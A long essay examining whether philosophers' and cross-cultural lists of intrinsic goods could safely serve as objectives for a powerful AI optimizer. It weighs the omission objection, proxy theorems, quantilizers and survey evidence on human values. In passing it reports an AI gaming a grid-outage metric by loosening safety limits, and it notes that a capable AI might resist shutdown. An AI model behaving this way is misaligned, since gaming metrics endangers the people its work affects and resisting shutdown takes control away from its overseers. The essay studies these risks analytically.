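One of Neth's own variations shows this. He replaces the value x + y with 1/(1 + e<sup>−(x+y)</sup>), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks worlds in the same order as before. The best world is now worth 0.999 and the world without beauty is worth 0.986. The optimizer has destroyed all the beauty, and Actual Balance still holds at (3, 3), but the world has lost only about 1% of its possible value.

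The following example is not from any of these papers. Suppose there are ten goods, the amount of each can't fall below zero, and the squares of the amounts can add up to at most 100. The best world has about 3.16 of each good. An optimizer whose list omits one good produces about 3.33 of each of the other nine and none of the tenth.

If the value of the world is the sum of the ten goods, it falls from 31.6 to 30, a loss of 5%. If it is their product, it falls from 100,000 to zero. Premise 2 is true in both cases, because the omitted good falls to zero. Premise 2 therefore doesn't imply catastrophe without a further claim about how goods combine, such as the suggestion that the value of the future is a product of factors.

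Optimizing for a very short list loses much of the possible value even if value is a sum. Optimizing for five of the ten goods produces a world worth 22.4, and optimizing for only one produces a world worth 10, less than a third of what was possible. So a pluralist who thinks that goods add up can consistently hold that optimizing for pleasure alone would be terrible and that optimizing for a nearly complete list would be fairly safe.

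The floor also makes a big difference if value is a product. Suppose the omitted good can't fall below 1, which is about a third of its level in the best world. The sum then falls by only 2%, and the product falls by about half instead of to zero.

### Complete lists with the wrong weights

An optimizer could do serious damage even with a list that omits nothing. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies "tradeoff proxies", which are objectives that include every attribute people care about and always count more of each as better, but trade them off at different rates than people would.

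One example from the literature is a restaurant run by an AI whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. The owners want a compromise. But an objective can rise with every increase in either meals or satisfaction and still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and no customer is satisfied.

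The general theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If the range of possible states is bounded, then for any state on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy leads the optimizer to that state. A complete list can therefore lead to an outcome as bad as the worst state on the frontier. In the ten-good example, one state on the frontier has 10 units of a single good and none of the other nine.

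This is a problem for lists of intrinsic goods because they rarely come with weights. Frankena listed candidates without saying how much each one counts, and Finnis declined to rank his seven goods. An optimizer would need an exchange rate between play and knowledge, and someone would have to supply it. Nussbaum's list is better protected, because a surplus of one capability cannot make up for falling below the threshold in another.

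The theorem shows that bad objectives exist, but not that anyone is likely to end up with one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they would need to know how probable each objective is to estimate the likelihood. The result also depends on the shape of the set of possible states, because sometimes every state on the frontier is quite good.

Another of their theorems illustrates how little an existence claim can establish. It shows that an objective can match human values closely almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst possible state, which a strong optimizer would then pursue. Cross and colleagues concede that such an objective isn't very natural. It would take extremely bad luck to end up with one, while people can easily leave a good off a list.

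### When an omitted good survives

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that some proxies are harmless and that stronger optimization doesn't always reduce the value of the result. The effect depends on the proxy, the available choices and the environment. The first theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rests on several assumptions, and premise 2 can fail where one of them is false.

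One assumption is that every omitted good takes up resources that the listed goods could use. If an optimizer would gain nothing by dismantling Saturn, it has no reason to destroy the beauty of the rings. Fewer goods are safe for this reason as the optimizer becomes more powerful, since a machine that can mine Saturn may well find a use for the material.

The model also assumes that reducing an omitted good always saves resources, which is sometimes false. Scientists who don't trust each other spend a lot of time checking each other's work, so an optimizer that cares only about knowledge has a reason to preserve trust. But it would preserve trust only to the extent that doing so saves more resources than it uses. Similarly, a factory owner who cares only about output lets the workers rest only for as long as rest makes them more productive. The optimizer will also drop the good once it finds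 a better means to its goal, as Arbital argued about freedom. Still, if total value is the product of the individual goods, even a modest amount of the omitted good could preserve a large part of the total.

A third assumption is that more of a listed good always improves the score. Nussbaum's thresholds don't work like this. Once everyone is securely above the threshold in all ten capabilities, an optimizer with only this goal has no reason to provide other goods or to take them away. Premise 2 would then fail for many omitted goods. But if "securely" means making it as certain as possible that nobody will ever fall below a threshold, the optimizer can always use more resources for reserves and defenses, which again leaves less for the omitted goods.

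Finally, the optimizer may be too weak. The first theorem describes where the process ends but, as Neth observes, not how fast the omitted goods decline. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that the danger comes from competence. A humanoid robot that moves at random falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

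They also describe an AI that maintains software for an electricity grid and earns a higher score for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them and makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. A less able system might have failed to get its changes accepted. The designers could fix this problem once they noticed it, but there are too many possible problems to rule them all out in advance.

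Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Frankena's eighteen-line list would not be nearly enough. However, the main theorem assumes that you can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. A second version lets the agent generalize within groups of outcomes, but still not between them. Lists of goods are useful because they generalize. Someone who values friendship in this world would value it in most others too. The theorem therefore counts less against lists than it first appears to.

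### Stopping in time

If a proxy does good before it does harm, people could try to stop in between. Suppose the world in Neth's two-good example starts at (1, 4), which is worth 5. Increasing happiness takes little of the budget at this point, so an optimizer that maximizes only happiness initially improves the world. If it uses up the spare budget and then trades beauty for happiness as efficiently as it can, the world reaches its best possible state, worth 6.64, before falling to 4.25. People who switched the optimizer off at the right moment would keep that best state.

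Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the objective as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as roughly how much value increases per unit of resources spent on it. At (1, 4), happiness is eight times as sensitive as beauty. People could list the attributes that are currently most sensitive, let the robot work for a while, and then update the list. Each round makes the world better as long as the robot works slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. If it could waste resources, it might destroy a huge amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain in a listed one, and the only safe course would be to switch it off immediately.

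They also consider a robot that leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it is, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. If people also keep updating the list so that it always contains the most and least sensitive attributes, the world eventually becomes as good as it can be.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every good, and if they could, they wouldn't need a proxy. The difficulty is worse in the case the omission objection describes, because the missing good may be one that nobody has thought of. People can't measure how sensitive such a good is, and they can't tell a robot to leave it alone. They could tell the robot to change as little as possible about the world as a whole, but then it couldn't do much good.

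Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires less knowledge. People let the optimizer run, stop it when things start getting worse, and then try to find a better proxy. They have to know whether the world is improving, but they don't have to measure anything precisely. Improvement can be hard to judge when effects are delayed, or when something unrelated, such as a natural disaster, makes things worse at the same time. A capable AI might also resist being switched off. And sometimes the people affected can't judge. The woman in the repeated day would accurately report every evening that she had had a wonderful day, so someone who remembers the earlier days would have to notice the problem.

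Another approach is to limit the optimizer from the start. Marklund and colleagues mention two common techniques, stopping an AI's training early and penalizing it for moving too far from some initial behavior. They prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that however little information designers can supply, some objective and some strength of optimization will together produce a better result than doing nothing, provided that the possible starting behaviors are not all equally good. The law doesn't specify the right strength. They also point out that limiting an AI's capabilities limits how much good it can do.

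Cross and colleagues favor designs such as quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from some top fraction of the available plans, ranked by score. Suppose it picks from the top 1%, and one plan in a million is a disaster. Its chance of picking a disaster is then at most one in 10,000, even if every disastrous plan gets a very high score. A maximizer would always choose a disaster if one had the highest score.

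Quantilizing works well against rare and bizarre plans, but ordinary plans may also lack a good that the list omits. If a school district wants higher scores in mathematics and reading, most of the top 1% of plans might cut music lessons. A quantilizer that picked at random from that 1% would probably choose a plan that cuts them.

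## Do the authors of well-known lists claim completeness?

Premise 1, that a list omits some good, is false if the list is complete. Some philosophers believed their lists were complete, others didn't, and their reasons differ a lot.

Frankena claimed the least, since he compiled his list from other philosophers' candidates, and it could be complete only if they had missed nothing. Nussbaum doesn't claim completeness for her political list either. Moore wrote in 1903 that personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things are by far the greatest goods we can imagine, which leaves room for lesser goods. He was content for readers to take his results as an illustration of the right method rather than as the correct answer.

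In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross counted four intrinsic goods: virtue, pleasure, knowledge, and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous. He couldn't discover anything else that was good in itself, except combinations of these. How much this supports the list's completeness depends on how well he searched. He offered his separate list of basic duties "without claiming completeness or finality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*).

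Finnis made the bolder claim that his seven goods cover all the basic purposes of human action. But he saw nothing special in the number seven, and he told readers they needn't accept the list exactly as it stood.

Finnis didn't try to prove the claim, because he considers the basic goods self-evident. He thinks we can't deduce from facts about human nature that knowledge is good, and can only ask ourselves whether it is good in itself. In *What Good is John Finnis?*, McCall (2020) contrasts this with the approach of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, on whom Finnis draws. On McCall's reading, Aquinas defines a human being as a rational, sentient, living, bodily substance, and derives part of the human good from each part of the definition.

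If goods correspond to the parts of a definition, a complete definition should yield a complete list. Self-evidence can't show that a list is complete, because it may be obvious that knowledge and friendship are good but not that there are only five other goods.

The natural law philosopher David Oderberg makes the boldest claim. In *Estructura y contenido del bien* ("Structure and Content of the Good"), he argues that the list is finite and that we already know what is on it. He holds that a basic good has to fulfil some general human capacity, so an undiscovered good would need a capacity that we either have or lack. If we have it, he asks how biologists, anthropologists and philosophers all overlooked it, and if we lack it, why we should expect ever to acquire it.

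This is a reasonable argument against goods that nobody has thought of. It doesn't apply to pleasure, family life or wild nature, which everybody knows about. Philosophers disagree over whether these need their own entries.

### Absorption

When a critic proposes a missing good, defenders of a list usually reply that the list already includes it under another name, as Frankena did with communion with God. Finnis regards courage, generosity and gentleness as ways of pursuing the basic goods. He also accounts for reputation, the last good on Frankena's list, by describing a sensible concern for it as a mixture of concern for truth, for harmony with other people and for practical reasonableness.

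Ross accounts for goods missing from his list, including Moore's two greatest goods, by treating them as combinations of goods that are on it. He analyzes aesthetic enjoyment as pleasure combined with insight into the object, and mutual love as a combination of two people's virtuous dispositions towards each other, their knowledge of each other, and the resulting pleasure.

Oderberg treats some apparent omissions as kinds or parts of goods already on his list. Comradeship in an army is a kind of friendship, and bodily integrity is part of health, which is part of life. He also rejects achievement as a separate good. Someone who climbs Everest may be pursuing life, knowledge, play or aesthetic experience, or several of these at once. He thinks that once we have said which, calling the climb an achievement explains nothing more.

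Some absorptions are clearly right. A list that includes friendship doesn't need another entry for friendship between soldiers. But absorption can be too easy, as Chappell (2020), in *On not saying more than we know*, complains about moral theories in general. Their defenders keep saying that a theory can accommodate some counterexample. In a sense it nearly always can, but that doesn't make the accommodation sensible. Chappell defended her own version of Finnis's theory in a 1998 book and later gave it up. She now thinks that the attempt to trace all human motives to seven goods is "either false or trivial", partly because people do many worthwhile things without pursuing an objective, such as greeting a friend on a railway platform or stopping to watch a bee clean its legs.

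Absorbing an omitted good into a listed one creates another problem if the list is an objective, because an optimizer can eliminate the absorbed good while maximizing the listed one. Take humor, which none of these authors lists and which Finnis could reasonably put under play. Suppose an hour of jokes produces one unit of play, an hour of chess two and an hour of football three. An optimizer maximizing play would arrange football all day and leave no time for jokes. Diminishing returns might help, but only if people get so tired of football that another hour of it adds less play than the first hour of jokes.

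The defender may reply that nothing has been lost, since people have as much play as possible. That reply is right if humor is valuable only as play. We can test such replies by asking whether the world would be any worse if an equal amount of something else under the same heading replaced the absorbed good. Soldiers who lost their comradeship but had equally close friendships elsewhere would perhaps lose little, but if football replaced every joke, most of us would think that something good had gone.

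### Solitude, wild nature and novelty

Solitude isn't on any of these lists either. Finnis could put it under practical reasonableness, which includes bringing one's emotions into harmony, or under religion, since people often want to be alone when they think about ultimate questions. A woman who spends a week walking by herself may be calming her emotions and thinking about such questions. But if that is all her solitude is good for, an optimizer could look for a quicker way to give her the same harmony and reflections, and fill the rest of the week with friends. If she also wanted to be alone for its own sake, she would lose something that isn't on the list.

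Chappell's 1998 list included the natural world as a basic good. Oderberg objects that no human capacity is directed at nature as such. He thinks people value its beauty, its contribution to life and health, and, if they are religious, its connection with God. On his view, nature has basic value only as reading a book or jogging does, as a means of taking part in other goods. An optimizer built on this view could replace a forest with a garden that was more beautiful, healthier to walk in and better suited to prayer. Some people would be pleased, but those who would miss the forest because it was wild should reject the claim that other goods account for nature's value.

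Finnis can account for novelty more easily. He holds that nobody ever finishes realizing a basic good, and that practical reasonableness requires people to see their lives as a whole and to look for new and better ways of carrying out their commitments. The woman in the repeated day can do neither, so the case is a weaker counterexample to Finnis than it first seems. However, this defense relies on a chapter-long account of practical reasonableness, and an optimizer given only the name of the good would have to infer the rest.

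A broader heading generally omits fewer goods but gives an optimizer less guidance about what to produce. A list whose only entry was "whatever is good" would omit nothing, but it would be useless. Chappell asks why, if we can reduce human aims to seven, we shouldn't reduce them further to one, called flourishing or utility. Finnis would answer that the goods are too different to combine, but Chappell suspects that if their differences stop the reduction at all, they would have stopped it long before it reached seven.

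Ross's combinations raise a slightly different problem. Virtue, knowledge and pleasure can all exist in large amounts without any two people loving each other, so an optimizer with Ross's list could produce a world of honest, learned, contented strangers. To produce love as well, it would need the information that these goods are worth more together, which the four entries don't contain.

### Disagreements among natural law theorists

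If reflection reliably identified the basic goods, philosophers who use similar methods should produce similar lists. To some extent they do. Oderberg compares five lists by natural law theorists, and all five include life, knowledge, friendship and the experience of beauty in some form. They differ about most of the rest:

| Proposed basic good | Finnis (1980) | Chappell (1998) | Oderberg (2000) | Murphy (2001) | Gómez-Lobo (2002) |
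|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | yes | no | yes, with work | yes, with work | yes, with work |
| Religion | yes | contemplation of God, if God exists | yes | yes | no |
| Practical reason or integrity | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Inner peace | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Pleasure | no | yes | no | no | no |
| The natural world | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Family | no | no | no | no | yes |

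Some of these disagreements are only about classification, and an optimizer would probably behave much the same whether work and play were one good or two. Germain Grisez, whose account Finnis largely followed, likewise splits practical reasonableness into integrity and authenticity. Oderberg removes practical reasonableness because he considers it a virtue, a good habit people need to pursue goods.

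The dispute over pleasure matters more. Chappell thought a person might smell the coffee in a delicatessen simply for pleasure. Oderberg thinks this makes sense only as part of something else, such as resting, learning something new, or possibly appreciating beauty. He also argues that pleasure can't be good in itself, because pleasure in watching animals being tortured is bad. On his view, an optimizer could remove any pleasure that didn't help people rest, learn or pursue some other good.

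Murphy defines inner peace as having no desires that one believes to be unsatisfied. Oderberg points out that someone could achieve this by having no desires at all. Removing people's desires might well be easier for an optimizer than satisfying them.

Finnis's list also changed. In 1980 he decided that having and raising children was not a separate basic good. He placed having a child under life, and raising one under friendship and knowledge. By 1997 he thought that marriage, which he defines as a committed union of a man and a woman, was a basic good that didn't reduce to friendship or to passing on life. He also moved aesthetic appreciation under knowledge and widened play to include skilful performance in work, so the list still had seven goods.

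By Finnis's own later standards, the 1980 list omitted a basic good, marriage. He had considered family life and treated it as part of other goods on the list, but he later decided that his discussion had missed something. If his later view was right, an optimizer using the original list could have provided plenty of friends and children without any marriages, and Finnis would have found the result lacking.

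Others think his original position was right. Oderberg puts family life under friendship. Chappell argues that people marry for the sake of further goods, so marriage can't be basic in the theory's own sense, and she suspects that some natural law theorists choose their goods to support particular moral conclusions. These disputes don't establish which list is correct, but they make it hard to be confident that any of the lists is complete, since people who have spent years on the question disagree about ordinary parts of life.

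### Were the lists meant to be maximized?

Finnis's more fundamental reply is that telling anyone to maximize the good is senseless, just as it would be senseless to add together the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book. Each basic good can reasonably seem the most important when we concentrate on it, and these goods have no common measure. Finnis would say that the machine in our example can't find the best possible day, because no scale ranks a day with more play against a day with more knowledge.

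He does allow some comparisons. If harm is unavoidable, it is better to stun someone than to wound them, and better to wound than to maim. Cost-benefit analysis is a sensible way to choose between techniques for reaching a definite objective. But people must follow certain rules. McCall notes that one of these forbids any act that in itself does nothing but damage or impede a basic good. Within these rules, people arrange their own lives. A scholar, for example, may give knowledge priority over friendship.

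Chappell finds it unclear what Finnis means by calling the goods incommensurable. Finnis can't mean that we may never give up some of one for more of another, since every sane person allows some trade-offs. Oderberg agrees with Finnis that we can't measure the basic goods and add them up, yet he ranks religion above the others. A house painter who could paint either a church or a barn should, other things being equal, paint the church, but he should paint the barn if only that job would earn enough to feed a starving family. Anyone who wanted to program an optimizer with a natural law list would have to settle such questions first.

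Nussbaum can reply similarly, since a list of minimum entitlements isn't something to maximize. Both replies succeed in defending the authors. We can't reasonably blame Finnis for the results of a procedure he calls irrational.

Moore can't make this reply, because he thought that we ought to produce as much good as possible. Ross can make only part of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his duty of beneficence is a duty to promote as much of his four goods as possible. In *The Nature of Goodness*, a chapter of his later book *Foundations of Ethics*, he writes that where no special duty applies, "our duty is just to produce as much good as we can".

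But special duties often do apply. Suppose keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good for him, while breaking it would produce 101 for James. Ross thinks you should keep the promise. He also came to divide the goods into two classes in *Moral Goodness*, the next chapter of the same book: worthy objects of admiration and worthy objects of satisfaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later view allows him to say that virtue is always a greater good than any amount of pleasure. An optimizer told to maximize the total of the four goods would ignore both the promise and this priority.

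Finnis and Oderberg make the strongest claims to completeness for their lists, but they reject maximization. Moore accepts maximization but claims much less for his list. None of them offers a list as both complete and safe to maximize, so someone who uses one of these lists as an objective can't rely on its author's authority and still has to answer the omission objection.

Someone could try giving the optimizer Finnis's whole theory instead of just his seven goods. Its rule against damaging a basic good would probably prevent some terrible outcomes, but the rule directly protects only the goods that Finnis counts as basic. The 1980 version would have protected marriage only as far as the seven goods required.

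## Do lists from different cultures agree?

Finnis, Oderberg and the other natural law theorists work in a single tradition, so the overlap between their lists is unsurprising. Similar lists from people who had never read one another would be better evidence that little is missing.

Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish live in a pond. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch some more. If most of the second catch is already marked, there are probably few fish they haven't seen. Suppose two people independently write down ten goods each, and eight are the same. The ecologists' formula multiplies the lengths of the lists and divides by the overlap, so the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8 = 12.5 goods. Twelve are on at least one list, so hardly anything is missing. If only four were the same, the estimate would be 25 goods, with nine on neither list.

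The formula assumes that the two people didn't influence each other and that every good is about equally easy to notice. If some are much easier to notice than others, both people will list the obvious ones and miss the same obscure ones, so the estimate will be too low.

### Alkire's comparison

The development economist Sabina Alkire compared many lists in *Dimensions of Human Development* (2002), drawing them from poverty studies, cross-cultural psychology, moral philosophy, quality-of-life research, participatory development and theories of basic needs. She also compared them with her own account. Her *Choosing Dimensions* (2008) prints 37 lists side by side, so readers can look for items that recur.

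By a rough count, about three-quarters of the 37 lists include health, food or physical survival. Nearly two-thirds include friendship, love or close relationships, and about half include knowledge or education. About eight include religion, and two of those are lists of what happy people tend to have in common, such as being married or extroverted.

Some items appear on only one list. Weather is on a 1976 list of Americans' concerns, a sense of immortality is on a 1960 list of the hidden needs that advertisers appeal to, and alcohol is on a list of the causes of joy. Living with concern for other species, which is harder to dismiss as an oddity, also appears only once, on Nussbaum's list. Counting how often an item appears can't show whether it is rare because it is unimportant or because most authors overlooked it.

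Common items aren't all good either. Power is on several of the lists, and two psychologists included aggression. These lists describe what people want or need to express, which isn't always good in itself. Still, friendship turns up in so many places that it is hard to explain as a local fashion, which is decent evidence that it belongs on a list of intrinsic goods.

Many of the lists had purposes that explain their gaps. The United Nations' Millennium Development Goals don't mention friendship, presumably because governments were setting targets for themselves. The psychologist Milton Rokeach left health off his list of 18 ultimate values, which include salvation, wisdom and a world at peace, but this doesn't show that health is unimportant.

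None of the 37 lists has an entry for humor or solitude, which is more worrying for a defender of lists. The closest entries are amusement and recreation, which a person could have without hearing a joke. People joke in every society that we know of, so unfamiliarity can't explain why these authors left humor out. Perhaps they thought it too minor to mention, or assumed that play or pleasure covered it.

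### How the lists were made

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef proposed nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, leisure, creation, identity and freedom. He held that these are the same in every culture and that only the ways of satisfying them differ. A village festival and a chess club might both satisfy the need for leisure. This distinction makes agreement easy to find, since any custom that looks like a new good can count as a new way of meeting an old need. Even so, he thought transcendence might one day become a tenth universal need.

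The British social theorists Len Doyal and Ian Gough derived their list by argument instead of collecting it. They started from the claim that whatever people want from life, they need physical health and enough autonomy to take part in their society. They then listed what everyone requires for these two things, including nutritious food, protective housing, security in childhood, basic education and significant close relationships. Gough's *Lists and Thresholds* (2003) compares the theory with Nussbaum's. Both lists include relationships, but Doyal and Gough treat them in their argument as a means to health and autonomy. An optimizer that applied this argument literally would preserve people's friendships only until it found a better way to keep them healthy and autonomous. Two lists can therefore share an item that is an intrinsic good on only one of them.

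For the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor* project, Deepa Narayan and colleagues asked poor people what a good life would be. The list in Alkire's chapter comes from the part of the project in which researchers held discussions with about 20,000 people in 23 countries. Its six headings are material, bodily, social and psychological well-being, security, and freedom of choice and action. The details are more specific than those on most philosophers' lists, and include enough food, a good appearance, confidence in the future, security in old age, and being able to bring up children and see them married and settled. Philosophers could place most of these under existing entries, though few would have thought to mention appearance.

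In his best-known survey, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people in 20 countries to rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. He grouped the values into ten types: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. The ratings clustered in similar ways in very different countries, with people who rated one value highly also tending to rate related values highly.

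This is good evidence that the ten types are meaningful across cultures, but weaker evidence that there are only ten, because people mostly rated values that Schwartz had supplied. He has argued that nearly any value from another culture's list fits one of his types. He may be right, but the types are broad, so an optimizer that provided plenty of hedonism might still leave out the particular pleasure someone cared about.

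### Copied lists

Most of the 37 lists come from scholars in Europe and North America, and many of them read one another. As Alkire notes, the psychologist Carol Ryff built her six dimensions of wellness from the ideas of eight earlier thinkers, including Abraham Maslow, whose list of needs is also in the chapter. Maureen Ramsay's 1992 list matches Maslow's 1943 list almost item by item, and many of Schwartz's 56 values came from Rokeach's earlier survey. An item that five authors borrow from Maslow appears six times, but the evidence for it is not much better than if it had appeared once.

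Finnis and Nussbaum look more independent, since they disagree about so much. If we match their lists generously, they share five goods: life, play, practical reason, friendship (with affiliation) and knowledge (with senses, imagination and thought). The ecologists' formula then gives 7 × 10 / 5 = 14 goods. Twelve of them are on at least one of the lists, so only about two would be missing. But affiliation includes equal standing with others, which a person can have without friends. If we count only life, play and practical reason as matches, the estimated total rises to about 23, with nine missing.

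Even the higher figure may be too low, because both philosophers draw on Aristotle, Finnis partly through Aquinas. They may have missed some of the same goods because Aristotle missed them.

Comparing lists can also make them look more alike than they are. The list Alkire attributes to Finnis's 1980 book includes inner peace and the environment, but neither is among the book's seven goods. These additions make Finnis appear to agree with Narayan's interviewees about peace of mind and with Nussbaum about nature. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Alkire's version of the list keeps inner peace but drops the environment. She was adapting Finnis for development projects, where this flexibility is helpful, but it makes her tables weaker as independent evidence that the original authors agreed.

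### What counts as harmony?

Harmony is one item that many cultures seem to share. *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* reports how 2,799 adults in cities in 12 countries defined happiness. Among the answers that described a psychological state, harmony was the most common kind in every country except Croatia. It was especially common in Italy, Hungary and South India, and less so in Mexico. The participants wrote their own answers, so the researchers could not have suggested harmony to them, but the researchers did decide which answers to count as harmony.

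Alkire's chapter covers several kinds of harmony. Rokeach lists inner harmony, which he explains as freedom from inner conflict. Narayan's interviewees spoke of harmony within families and communities, and of harmony that includes a spiritual life and religious observance. Finnis's list, in Alkire's version, includes harmony with a source of meaning greater than anything human. Frankena meant the harmony and proportion of a piece of music or of a whole life.

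Inner harmony and family harmony can conflict. Suppose a young woman wants to leave her village to study, and her parents want her to stay and marry. The family may have peace if she gives in, but she may be torn for years, whereas if she goes, she may feel at peace with herself while her parents refuse to speak to her. An optimizer told to maximize harmony could give her inner harmony by removing her wish to study, and family harmony would follow. This would satisfy Rokeach's definition, but it would appall many people who call harmony a part of happiness.

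When people in 12 countries all mention harmony, they agree that something called harmony is good, but a list that contains only the word may still omit the kind a particular person meant. The same is true of friendship. Villagers who all owe each other help have friends, and so do two people who chose each other in college, but each might find the other's kind of friendship a poor substitute.

### The Global Flourishing Study

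*The Global Flourishing Study* (2025) is the largest recent source of evidence. It presents the first main results of a survey that follows more than 200,000 people in 22 countries over several years. Each country's sample is nationally representative. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the samples together reflect more than half of the world's population.

The researchers built the study around five domains: happiness and satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, good character, and close relationships. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who helps to lead the study, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the team chose these domains because nearly everyone wants each of them for its own sake. A sixth domain, financial and material stability, covers the means of keeping the other five.

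This is close to a pluralist list of intrinsic goods, with survey evidence that people in very different countries accept it. But requiring that nearly everyone want a good excludes whatever only some people want. Many people consider communion with God the most important thing in their lives, while others don't believe there is a God to commune with. Some people passionately defend wild nature, while many others would rather have a road. Such a list omits both goods, and it is likely to get shorter as more cultures are consulted. Agreement makes the remaining items more credible, but the list achieves that agreement partly by leaving out goods that people disagree about.

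Besides the core domains, the researchers asked about optimism, peace, balance, pain, trust and loneliness, as they explain in Live Science's *What does it take for people to flourish?*. The Human Flourishing Program, the Harvard center behind the study, also mentions spiritual practice among the topics covered.

The program reports that people in richer countries tend to rate their lives more highly and feel more financially secure, but that national income per person appears negatively correlated with meaning and purpose. A survey that asked only about life evaluation and money would have made richer countries look better off overall. The results show that a good left off the list may not rise along with those on it, though they don't prove that wealth destroys meaning, since countries differ in many other ways.

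Open-ended questions can find goods that a fixed questionnaire misses. The Pew Research Center (2021) asked nearly 19,000 adults in 17 advanced economies what makes life meaningful and let them answer in their own words. Family was the most common answer in 14 of the 17. But people answering over the phone mention whatever comes to mind first. Somebody who talks about her children and her job may value privacy just as much and not think of it until she has lost it. Also, none of the 17 places was poor, so the survey couldn't detect goods that matter more to people in poorer places.

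Poverty research has gaps of this kind because researchers often choose dimensions for which data already exist. Alkire (2007) drew attention to things that poor people value but surveys rarely measure, such as being able to go about without shame. The Human Development Index covers income, education and length of life partly because most countries had comparable figures for them. It leaves out shame, so an optimizer given the index as its goal would not aim to reduce shame.

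### A psychologically rich life

For decades psychologists mostly described a good life as either happy or meaningful. Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues think this leaves out a third possibility, the psychologically rich life. *A psychologically rich life* (Oishi and Westgate, 2022) defines it as a life with a variety of interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. The woman in the repeated day doesn't have such a life, no matter how happy she is or how meaningful her evening thoughts are.

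Oishi's team asked almost 4,000 people in Angola, Germany, India, Japan, Norway, Portugal, Singapore, South Korea and the United States which of the three lives they would choose if they could have only one. Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically Rich Life* gives the ranges across the nine countries:

| Life chosen | Lowest share in any country | Highest share in any country |
|---|---|---|
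| Happy | 49.7% | 69.9% |
| Meaningful | 14.2% | 38.5% |
| Psychologically rich | 6.7% (Singapore) | 16.8% (Germany) |

In every country a majority or very nearly a majority chose the happy life. These figures measure how many people would put richness first when forced to choose, not how many value it, because a person who picks the happy life may still want plenty of new experiences in it. For a critic of lists, even 7% is a lot, since these people would apparently give up both happiness and meaning for a good that the standard theories didn't mention.

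The team also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they regretted most, and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or psychologically richer. About 28% of the Americans said richer. Among the Koreans, about 35% said richer, 27.6% happier and 37.4% more meaningful. One person regretted not going to a four-year college and missing "some interesting experiences". Everyone had to choose one of the three answers, even someone whose real regret was having treated a brother unfairly, so the survey could reveal richness as an omitted good but could not reveal a fourth good.

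It is also uncertain whether richness is a separate good. Finnis might say that a varied and surprising life is one with a lot of knowledge, play and aesthetic experience. Todd Kashdan, a psychologist who has spent his career studying curiosity, says in *Psychological Richness* that he wanted the idea to be right but thinks his colleagues accepted it too quickly.

*The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life* (Oishi and Cha, 2026) offers some evidence that a rich life is distinct from a happy one. In two studies, with 158 and 435 participants, happiness and satisfaction were the emotions most characteristic of a happy life. Rich lives had grief in both studies, along with passion and delight in one and thrill and compassion in the other. The samples are small, and the results don't show that grief is good for anyone. But an optimizer that maximized happiness would have a strong reason to prevent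 grief, and doing so might make lives less rich.

### Words with no English equivalent

Psychologists who look for new goods usually start with concepts they already have. In *Positive cross-cultural psychology*, Tim Lomas complains that researchers identified many concepts by testing mainly affluent American undergraduates, then presented them as universal. He has tried to find other concepts by collecting words with no English equivalent.

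Lomas (2016), in *Towards a positive cross-cultural lexicography*, gathered 216 "untranslatable" words connected with well-being and sorted them into feelings, relationships and aspects of character. Examples in the Christian Science Monitor's *What can we learn from 'untranslatable' words?* include the Portuguese *saudade*, a melancholy longing for a distant person, place or thing, and the Japanese *natsukashii*, a nostalgia that combines happiness at a memory with sadness that it is only a memory. The British Psychological Society adds the Chinese *wu wei*, which means acting in an entirely natural and effortless way.

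A list written in English can cover a good that English has no word for. An English speaker can understand *natsukashii* from a one-sentence explanation and has probably felt it, and Ross might analyze it as a combination of pleasure and knowledge of one's past. But people who write lists are likely to start from the words they have, and someone who writes "happiness" may not think of a feeling that is partly sad. An optimizer told to promote "happiness" might give a Portuguese emigrant so many pleasant distractions that she never longed for home. She might feel better every day and still think, if asked, that she had lost something.

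Lomas keeps adding words to his collection and welcomes suggestions from the public. Many of the new words may turn out to name varieties of goods already on the lists, but new ones keep turning up, so the search is not close to finished.

Cultures can also disagree about how much of a good is desirable. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) reports that many societies don't rank happiness among their top values, and that people's ideal level of happiness differs substantially across regions. Almost everyone may agree that happiness belongs on the list, yet many of them would not want an optimizer to maximize their happiness.

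## Can thought experiments show what a list omits?

Comparing lists reveals only goods that somebody has already written down. A philosopher can also test a single list by imagining a world that contains everything on it and asking whether that world is missing anything.

Thought experiments can test a list for omissions in two ways. In subtraction, you imagine a world with as much as possible of every listed good, take away one thing that isn't on the list, and ask whether the world is worse. Yudkowsky did this when he imagined removing boredom from an otherwise human mind. In comparison, you imagine two worlds that have equal amounts of every listed good but differ in one other respect, and ask whether one is better. If so, the list omits something that matters.

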